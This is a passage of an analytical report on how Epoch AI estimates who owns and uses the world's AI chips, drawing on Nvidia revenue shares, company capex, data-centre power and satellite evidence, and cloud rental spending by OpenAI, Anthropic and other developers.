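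| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% |
| Oracle | not given | 125,000 | 4.7% |

Some of the similarity between the two sets of shares comes from the scaling. Omdia's figures are independent evidence of the companies' relative purchases, such as Microsoft buying roughly twice as much as Meta, but not of the absolute numbers. Omdia's counts may well be too low. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate, though it never confirmed that it did.

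Epoch AI then averages the estimates and converts them from shares of Nvidia's total revenue into shares of its data-centre revenue. The converted shares are higher because data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and cloud companies presumably don't buy gaming cards. Microsoft's share is 21%, Meta's is 11%, and Amazon and Google have 8% each.

These shares do not fit Nvidia's disclosures for 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%, and Oracle probably had less than 8%, so the four large cloud providers would have had under 45% of data-centre revenue, but Nvidia put their share at about 50%. Some of them must have increased their share, so Epoch AI raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and Oracle to between 7% and 8%. It also raised Meta to about 13%, based on its capital expenditure, and kept Microsoft at 21%. For the quarter to January 2026, Epoch AI scaled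 all five down to a combined 53% to match Nvidia's "slightly over 50%".

Even after these changes, the four cloud providers account for only 46% or 47% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a typical quarter of 2025. That fits the constraint of "approximately 50%", but the constraint is loose, since three percentage points of that revenue were worth nearly $6 billion in fiscal 2026.

### Testing the shares against capital expenditure

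Large companies report their total capital expenditure (capex) every quarter, but not how much of it went on AI chips. The total is an upper limit on what a company spent on Nvidia's equipment. To check a company's estimated share of Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI divides the spending that share implies by the company's capex and judges whether the result is plausible. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI compute.

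With Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026, the 2025 shares work out roughly as follows.

| Company | Share of data-centre revenue | Implied Nvidia spending | Capex | Nvidia's part of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | $41bn | $110bn | 37% |
| Meta | 13% | $25bn | $72bn | 35% |
| Oracle | 7.5% | $14.5bn | $35bn (year to November) | 41% |

All three results are plausible, but so are many others. If Meta had accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, it would have spent $21 billion, or 30% of its capex, and the total alone does not rule that out. Epoch AI chose 13% because, if Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the fraction of its capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That seems odd for a company whose spending was rising quickly because of AI, but it could have happened if Meta spent unusually heavily that year on land and buildings for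 chips that would arrive later.

Epoch AI also sketched a model that estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex. It gave shares of about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both lower than those Epoch AI adopted. Epoch AI considers these results consistent with the analysts' estimates and has left a full model for later. So capex supports a share of 11% to 14% for Meta, though the case for the upper half of that range is not strong.

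Capex matters more for Oracle, because Omdia's 2024 estimate is the only one from an analyst. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had capex in a ratio of about 3 to 2 to 1, which on its own would give Oracle 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI chose a higher share because Oracle leases its data centres instead of building them, and says that the "vast majority" of its capex pays for equipment. If that is right, the 41% in the table may be too low. Oracle also buys ordinary servers and some AMD chips, but for the 41% to be correct, these would have to account for much of the remaining $20 billion.

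Capex is a much poorer guide to how much Google and Amazon bought from Nvidia. Google spent about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta, but it could still have bought less from Nvidia because it also buys its own chips, called TPUs. It spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs alone, and Epoch AI thinks the servers, networks and buildings around them brought the total cost to several times that. Amazon has its own chips too, and a large minority of its capex goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

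The evidence for Google and Amazon comes mostly from reported orders. The Information, a technology news site, reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, equal to about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Some of these orders were later cancelled or delayed, but each company presumably bought other Nvidia chips as well. Epoch AI concludes that Google and Amazon each probably had more than 5%. It doubts that either reached 15%, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta. Within those limits, the estimate of 9% for each company largely reflects a choice to treat them alike.

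Amazon's future share may be easier to estimate. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the eight quarters to July 2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter. Suppliers rarely give such a figure for a named customer.

### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue is not quite its share of the chips, because large buyers pay less for each one. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers. To correct for this, let *p* be the full price of a chip, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* the share of chips that they buy. A hyperscaler pays *p*(1 − *d*) and everyone else pays *p*, so the average price is:

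*hp*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)*p* = *p*(1 − *hd*)

Dividing revenue by this average price gives too few chips for a hyperscaler, whose real price is lower. The count has to go up by the ratio of the average price to the hyperscaler's price:

*p*(1 − *hd*) ÷ *p*(1 − *d*) = (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If hyperscalers buy half the chips (*h* = 0.5) at a 5% discount, the correction factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. At a 10% discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Nvidia sold roughly 1,015,000 chips outside the China-specific range in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft's 21% share of revenue would give it 213,000 of those chips before the correction and between 219,000 and 225,000 after it.

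*h* is a share of chips, but Epoch AI's figure of about half is a share of Nvidia's revenue. Correcting for this changes the factor for a 10% discount only slightly, from 1.056 to 1.053. The size of the discount is less certain, because it rests on one firm's comparison with neoclouds, and some neoclouds get help from Nvidia that may narrow the gap.

AMD is the other supplier whose chips have to be split between customers, and the evidence for its split is thinner. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the Meta and Microsoft figures as high-end estimates and carries them forward to 2025, with a range of 30% to 60% for Meta. AMD sells so few chips compared with Nvidia that an error in these shares barely affects the overall ranking.

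### Who owned how much at the end of 2025

Summing across chip suppliers, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The series starts in 2024 because Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023, and totals based on less than a year of past data were unstable.

The five companies own only around 60% of Nvidia's chips, but their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon also get all of their own chips. Google ranks first because of its own chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world total, and nearly 4 million of that came from TPUs (interval 3.1 million to 4.5 million). Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that every other hyperscaler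 relies mainly on Nvidia.

Google's lead depends on comparing different chips by peak arithmetic performance, which may overstate the TPU's relative performance. It also depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own, so Epoch's total for Meta is somewhat low.

Comparing the intervals for different companies can mislead, because they share a source of error. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta both have more than it estimates. Their intervals can therefore overlap even though almost no plausible set of assumptions puts Meta's Nvidia holdings above Microsoft's.

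Epoch AI first put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, and readers may still see that lower figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) explains the change. The model had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", the category for owners it does not track separately. This added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total until Epoch AI fixed it on 15 April 2026. The size of the error fits the revision, since holdings equal to 71% of 20 million H100e would be just under 68% of 21 million. The launch announcement is dated 6 April but now gives the share as "over 70%", so Epoch AI must have edited the text after the correction.

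### The remainder, and 2026

CoreWeave is probably the largest owner of Nvidia chips after the five hyperscalers. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to companies other than CoreWeave, the hyperscalers, xAI and the Chinese buyers, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of that quarter. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and they may own most of it. Tesla, one of the few other companies to give a figure, claims it had 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025.

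Nvidia also reports on "sovereign AI", its name for projects that countries promote to build up their own AI capacity. These projects made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. They are usually owned by companies rather than governments, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding sovereign AI revenue to neocloud revenue would count some sales twice. On the August 2026 call, Nvidia said it makes its sovereign sales mainly through regional neoclouds.

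Judging by the same call, ordinary businesses seem to be a small part of the remainder. Over the previous twelve months, Nvidia had sold $8 billion of equipment to carmakers for their own sites, and $7 billion to financial, manufacturing and health-care companies combined. Even if all of this counts as ACIE revenue, it is about 14% of the $109 billion total for those months. Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Hyperscalers rent some of that capacity, but it still counts toward the neoclouds' total.

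Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its 71% estimate because the data were not final. In late November, its list of chip research included new sales data but no newer ownership estimate. Nvidia's figures suggest that the five companies' share of new Nvidia chips has fallen. Nvidia's hyperscale category, which now includes the company that Nvidia moved, fell from 68% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026 to between 55% and 57% in each quarter since.

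Google's fast-growing TPU shipments have the opposite effect, but Anthropic has started ordering TPUs for itself, so we can no longer safely assume that Google owns all of them.

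## Checking ownership against operators' filings, power and data centres

An analyst can estimate a company's chip holdings without knowing what it bought by finding the sites where its chips run, measuring how much power those sites can supply, and dividing by the power each chip needs. This is the best evidence for CoreWeave, because Nvidia does not disclose CoreWeave's purchases. For other companies, analysts can use this method to check estimates based on sales.

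### Power per chip

The arithmetic is a single division:

*number of chips = power capacity ÷ power per chip*

Both terms have to refer to the same kind of power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or 1,275 watts including its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking. Other computing equipment in the data centre adds about 14%, bringing the chip's total *IT power* to 1,454 watts. To account for cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI assumes that a whole site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power if a hyperscaler runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise.

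| What "100 megawatts" refers to | Watts per H100 | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 700 | 143,000 |
| Servers | 1,275 | 78,000 |
| All IT equipment | 1,454 | 69,000 |
| Whole site (at 1.4 times IT power) | 2,035 | 49,000 |

Companies often don't specify whether their power figures cover only IT equipment or whole sites. OpenAI's compute came to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that this is IT power. If the figure covers whole sites, the IT power was only 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts.

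### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave is unusual in having published both figures needed for the calculation. Its March 2025 filing to sell shares to the public gave the number of GPUs it had running and the power available to them. The company has since reported power every quarter, but not the number of GPUs.

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
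| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | not given | 850 MW |

CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW during 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Almost all of these GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, because CoreWeave did not start deploying Blackwell chips until early 2025. The figure is within about 1% of the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI gets from server specifications, which is good evidence that CoreWeave reports IT power. If it reported whole-site power, the figure should be nearer 2,000 watts.

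In 2025 CoreWeave's capacity rose by another 490 MW. Newer chips need more power. Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, including each chip's share of other IT equipment. The extra capacity could have powered 333,000 H100s but only 217,000 B300s. To estimate the mix, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them some weeks or months later. This gives an estimate of 247,000 new GPUs, with a 90% interval of 237,000 to 258,000.

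The interval is probably too narrow. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the installation delay and the power needs of Blackwell chips, but not for the chance that CoreWeave's mix differed from the average. CoreWeave was offering Blackwell racks to customers by February 2025, so Blackwell may well have made up a larger share of its purchases. In that case the GPU count is too high and the estimate of computing capacity is too low, since Blackwell chips do more work per watt.

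Adding these GPUs to 249,000 from earlier years gives about 497,000 installed at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e.

CoreWeave also owned chips that it had not yet installed. Its presentations in early 2025 showed about three months between buying a GPU and earning revenue from it. By the fourth quarter the delay was shorter, and managers said they had deployed more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs within weeks of getting the space for them. Epoch AI assumes a delay of five weeks for that quarter, partly because a full quarter's worth of idle chips would have tied up billions of dollars.

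In the June 2026 version of its methodology, Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's uninstalled stock at 79,000 GPUs and its total at about 520,000, but the listed parts add up to about 575,000. The uninstalled figure is probably wrong. Running 79,000 B200s and B300s would take roughly 170 MW, about what Epoch AI expected CoreWeave to add in the whole first quarter of 2026. With a five-week delay, only about 40% of those chips, or 32,000, should have been in storage at the new year. That would make the total about 529,000, within the published interval of 507,000 to 534,000. The stated total of 852,000 H100e also fits the smaller stock much better than the larger one.

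Epoch AI tested its count of installed GPUs against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that Hopper chips rent for $2 an hour and Blackwell chips for $3, that customers pay for 80% of the hours, and that new GPUs start work evenly through each quarter. On these assumptions, the fleet would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. However, about $3.5 billion of the estimate comes from older GPUs, whose number CoreWeave had already disclosed. More than half of the new capacity arrived in the last quarter and had little time to earn revenue. An error of 20% in the number of GPUs added that quarter would have changed the year's estimated revenue by less than 2%.

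A second check estimated CoreWeave's computing capacity using the ratio of capacity to power at Oracle's Abilene site. The result was 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate. The same calculation gives more than a million with the Abilene figures that Epoch AI published in November 2026, so the close match was partly luck.

CoreWeave had 1.5 GW of active power at the end of June 2026, after adding nearly 500 MW in three months, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion* (2026). If all the chips it had added since December were B200s and B300s, it had roughly 800,000 GPUs installed by the end of June.

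Estimates of an operator's GPU count should use active power rather than contracted capacity. CoreWeave's *We said we would, then we did* (2025) gives about 590 MW of active power at the end of September 2025 and 2.9 GW of contracted capacity. Much of the contracted capacity was at sites that had not opened, and dividing it by power per chip would have given nearly five times as many GPUs as the same calculation with active power.

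### Measuring a site from outside

Few operators publish as much as CoreWeave, so Epoch AI looks for physical evidence. AI data centres need cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, all of which tend to be visible in satellite images. Researchers count the cooling units and fans and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The next step is:

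*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The last term accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, images show seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, which the model converts to 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW.

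Air-quality permits also help, because diesel generators and gas turbines need them and the permits usually list the number and size of the machines. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup capacity, so an estimate of a site's power based on generators alone can be too low.

Power estimates based on cooling equipment can be badly wrong if researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model can't be used on them.

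Where other evidence was available, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure. That range overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using some of the same data. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a more cautious figure, with about 80% of its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means a range of about 360 to 700 MW. Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

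### xAI's Colossus sites

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has two large data centres in the Memphis area. The older one, Colossus 1, has about 230,000 GPUs, made up of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives it 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100e. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it announced more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, which is close.

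An estimate based on this site's grid supply would have missed nearly half of the GPUs installed there. According to the energy-data company Cleanview, a utility document from May 2025 shows that xAI was receiving 150 MW at the site and had asked for another 150 MW. The GPUs then installed needed about 278 MW for IT equipment alone. Gas turbines can supply power that doesn't appear in the utility's records.

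Site capacity can also fall while ownership stays the same. In September 2025 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus 1 to 209,000 H100e, because xAI had removed some of the chillers and a new substation did not yet appear to be connected. Epoch AI restored the higher figure for November. xAI presumably owned the same chips throughout, but may not have been able to run them all for about two months.

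Images of Colossus 2, the newer site, can also mislead. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* points out that they show neither a substation nor turbines, because xAI put its power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The site has since grown quickly.

| Date | Main evidence | GPUs | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cooling for about 200 MW, but turbines not fully connected | none counted | none counted | none counted |
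| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | First large cooling array in operation | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW | 440,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The GPU counts come from SpaceX's share-sale filing, as described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. For the first group, SpaceX gave about 110,000 "GB200 processors" and 210 MW of "compute power". Both terms are ambiguous. "Processors" must refer to single GPUs, at about 1,900 watts each. A GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, so if the filing counted modules, there would be 220,000 GPUs with only 955 watts each, less than the 1,200-watt rating of the chip alone. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power.

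The June figure is less certain than the earlier ones. It includes a planned expansion of at least 220,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI infers from the cooling and turbines that xAI completed on time. Power estimates based on that equipment are 5% to 10% below the 946 MW needed. The gap is well within the method's error, but the estimates cannot confirm that the last chips were running. Epoch AI still listed the site at 946 MW on 6 November and had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e by 30 November, so the increase probably reflects new evidence about work done over several months.

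These sites also offer evidence about the identity of the unnamed customer that Nvidia moved into its hyperscale category. That company bought about $29 billion of Nvidia equipment in the nine quarters to April 2026. If networking made up the usual share, about $25 billion of this went on chips. At the late-2025 prices used in the sales count, all the GPUs attributed to the two Colossus sites by June 2026 would have cost about $24 billion. The match is rough, since discounts and prices in other years could move either figure by several billion dollars, but it supports Gene Munster's view that the customer is SpaceX. The timing also supports his view, because SpaceX began renting out Colossus 1 a few months before Nvidia cited a change in the customer's business model.

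By January 2026 the customer had spent about twice as much on chips as the GPUs then running at Colossus would have cost. If the customer is SpaceX, installation delay would put Epoch AI's estimate of 550,000 H100e for xAI at the end of 2025 far below what the company had bought.

### Huawei's Horinger site

The estimate for Colossus is backed by a company filing, but the one for Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, relies more on satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026) estimates 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e in three working buildings. Researchers judged each building separately. In March 2026 one of them had cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the researchers did not count it as working. By May its fans had left coloured streaks in the images, as moving objects do, and cars were parked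 outside, so they counted it.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling equipment at these three buildings and a fourth, not yet working, suggests a capacity of 286 MW. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. To allow for unfilled space, Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding Horinger New Area. This district-wide average may not fit Huawei's halls. If full, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e.

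Comparing this site with an American one by power alone would overstate its computing capacity. Horinger had 18% as much IT power as the June estimate for Colossus 2, but only 7% as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also gives the 7% figure. Horinger's chips, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs according to Xataka, do about 40% as much peak computing per megawatt as those at Colossus 2.

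Nobody can see from above which chip models are installed at Horinger, so Epoch AI infers the mix from estimates of Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation. An error in those estimates carries over into the figure for Horinger, so the site is not an independent test of how many chips Huawei has sold.

### Which way the errors run

Some errors make a count based on sites lower than one based on sales, and others make it higher.

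| Source of error | Effect on the site-based count | Example or rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage or transit | Lower | About 6% of CoreWeave's GPUs at the end of 2025 |
| Retired chips still in the sales total | Lower | Perhaps 8,500 CoreWeave GPUs in 2023 |
| Undiscovered sites | Lower | About half of world compute |
| Server power mistaken for IT power | Lower | 12% |
| Average consumption mistaken for capacity | Lower | 20% to 40% |
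| Whole-site power mistaken for IT power | Higher | 20% to 40% |
| Empty racks counted as full | Higher | About 30% at Horinger's assumed occupancy |
| Contracted power mistaken for active power | Higher | Nearly five times for CoreWeave in September 2025 |
| Landlord and tenant both counted | Higher | Up to double for the site |

A failed chip left in its rack is included in both the sales count and the site count, because the site count is calculated from power capacity as if all of it served working chips. Once the operator replaces the failed chip, the sales count includes both chips, but the site count includes only the replacement.

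When several companies share a location, an estimate can also get the total right but divide it wrongly between them. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft sites there. An analyst who assigned all the area's power to Meta would have credited it with Amazon's and Microsoft's chips. Legal ownership can be shared even within one building, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes of some xAI sites.

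Site data can't yet be used to check estimates of the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find. The 46% figure relies on chip sales for its estimate of world compute, so it can't be used to check the sales-based total.

Even for a single company, the two methods may share evidence. Epoch AI uses its ownership data to decide which chips are likely to be at a site, but it also bases its ownership figures for xAI on site data, and those for Amazon partly so. It tries to avoid circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. For xAI, though, agreement between the two databases is no evidence that either is right. The comparison is more useful for Microsoft and Meta, whose ownership estimates do not come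 from site data, although Epoch AI still uses sales data to infer which chip models are likely to be at their sites.

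## Tracing rented cloud capacity to its users

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, roughly twice as much as CoreWeave owned. Ownership tables list neither OpenAI nor Anthropic because both rent nearly all of their compute, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company. Among large companies that mainly develop AI models, only xAI owned most of the compute it used.

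### What a tenant controls

Large developers usually reserve a cluster, a fixed set of linked chips, for several years. SemiAnalysis calls five-year contracts typical. During the contract, the developer decides what runs on the chips and can switch them from training a model to serving customers. The cloud company keeps the machines working and generally can't rent them to anyone else.

Smaller users can rent by the hour. They also choose what to run, but they can't count on having the same capacity next month, because the cloud company can raise the price or run out of machines.

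Customers that use a model through an API (application programming interface) have much less control. They pay to send requests to a model that someone else runs. They don't choose the chips and can't use them for anything else, so it makes little sense to say that they hold compute.

The user of the chips is harder to identify when a cloud company hosts a developer's model and sells access to it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. The developer may earn money from those chips without being able to move them to its own research. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting. Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes these chips. OpenAI did not pay for the computing and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue, so the estimate for OpenAI probably excludes them.

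This makes the two companies' figures hard to compare. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Counting the hosted chips for both companies could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e, or 1.8 times Anthropic's. Excluding them for both would lower Anthropic's total by roughly 10%, to about 1.1 million, leaving OpenAI with about 1.6 times as much. The case for counting the Microsoft-hosted chips as OpenAI's has since weakened, because OpenAI gave up its share of that revenue in April 2026.

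### Five developers

Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer in September 2026 with estimates for five US developers. The estimates cover chips available for research, training and running models, including chips that are idle at times. The latest are for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Main evidence | H100e (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own figures for power capacity | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
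| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips, a guess at the lab's share, and cloud contracts | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Chips at the Colossus sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

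**OpenAI** has published its power capacity for three year-ends: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI assumes, as it does for CoreWeave, that new capacity has the mix of chips Nvidia was selling shortly before. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts (MW) in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s, at 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, at 1,000 watts. The H100s would use 60 MW and the A100s 40 MW, enough for 40,000 of each. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, but its computing capacity quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt.

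**Anthropic** has published no such figures. The estimate of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips, and calculates an average of 865 H100e per megawatt. The two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e on their own, so a total above a million is plausible.

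The main difficulty in estimating Google DeepMind's compute is working out how Google divides its own chips. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes chips running Gemini models for business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the 3.4 million H100 equivalents that Google probably had running. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's total. If both SemiAnalysis and the finance chief were right, only about 10% of Google's compute would be left for consumer Gemini, advertising, search and all other internal uses, which seems too little.

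Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. The company said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, not to generative AI. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab uses between 33% and 80% of the company's running chips, and says this range is rough. Its estimate for SpaceXAI is much narrower, because SpaceX has disclosed how many GPUs it has and xAI was not yet renting them out in 2025.

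### From a rental bill to a number of chips

A developer's spending on rented compute gives another way to estimate how many chips it uses:

*H100e rented = spending per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)*

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $2 an hour each, that would pay for 930,000 H100e running all year. But this is an average, and OpenAI had far more chips in December than in January. It spent $6.8 billion in 2024, so if spending grew at a steady rate, OpenAI was spending about $24.5 billion a year by the end of 2025.

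| Price per H100e-hour | Average during 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 1.43 million | 2.15 million |
| $1.50 | 1.24 million | 1.86 million |
| $2.00 | 0.93 million | 1.40 million |
| $2.50 | 0.74 million | 1.12 million |
| $3.00 | 0.62 million | 0.93 million |

Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. That is close to the 1.74 million it gets from power capacity. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a particular date, while yearly spending has to be converted into a rate first.

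Converting cloud spending into H100-equivalents (H100e) requires the price per H100e, not the price of the chip the customer rents. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and a GPU in a GB200 rack for $3.30. The newer GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, so the price per H100e was the same. An analyst who divided OpenAI's spending by $3.30 and treated the result as H100e would underestimate its compute by 60%.

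Anthropic's bill is harder to reconcile with its power capacity. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much power. Under the same assumption of steady growth, Anthropic would have paid about $1.03 per H100e-hour at the end of the year and OpenAI about $1.60. Some gap makes sense because Anthropic uses many Google and Amazon chips, which cost less for the same peak computing rate. A late surge in Anthropic's capacity could also explain part of the gap, or the memo's figure could be too high.

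Rental prices became a much worse guide to capacity in 2026. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. If these are Blackwell GPUs, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who knew only the payment and assumed $2 per H100e-hour would infer 630,000 H100e.

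Anthropic may also be paying well above the usual price for its SpaceX capacity, which costs $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, but its chip count almost certainly did not grow in proportion.

### The share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By the September estimates, the three had a combined total of about 3.6 million H100e. Their share depends on which world total that number is divided by.

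| World total at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million | 18% |
| Chips running, if installation takes one quarter | 16 million | 22% |
| Chips running, if installation takes two quarters | 12 million | 30% |

The estimates for the three developers cover chips that are available for use, so the total they are divided by should leave out chips in warehouses or on their way to a data centre. Dividing by all chips sold understates the developers' share.

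The number of chips running is uncertain, and assuming the same delay for every chip can make the estimate too low. The world's stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100e. If every chip took a year to start running, only 6.7 million H100e would be running. Epoch AI gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. About 11 million would then be running, because a third of the new chips would already be in use. Real delays probably vary less than this, but the same effect suggests that 12 million is a low estimate.

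Adding Google DeepMind and Meta's lab brings the total for the five developers to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of 16 million. A two-quarter installation delay reduces the overall total to 12 million. It also reduces the five developers' total to about 5.7 million, because Google and Meta would have had fewer chips running. The five's share is then 47%, compared with 51% if their total is left unadjusted. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half therefore holds, but only narrowly if installation is slow.

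The rest of the world's compute goes to smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommender systems, and models for images, video and biology, among other uses. The largest developers' share is probably rising. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and their share rose by a third each year, they would have 40% in two and a half years.

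### Chains of rental

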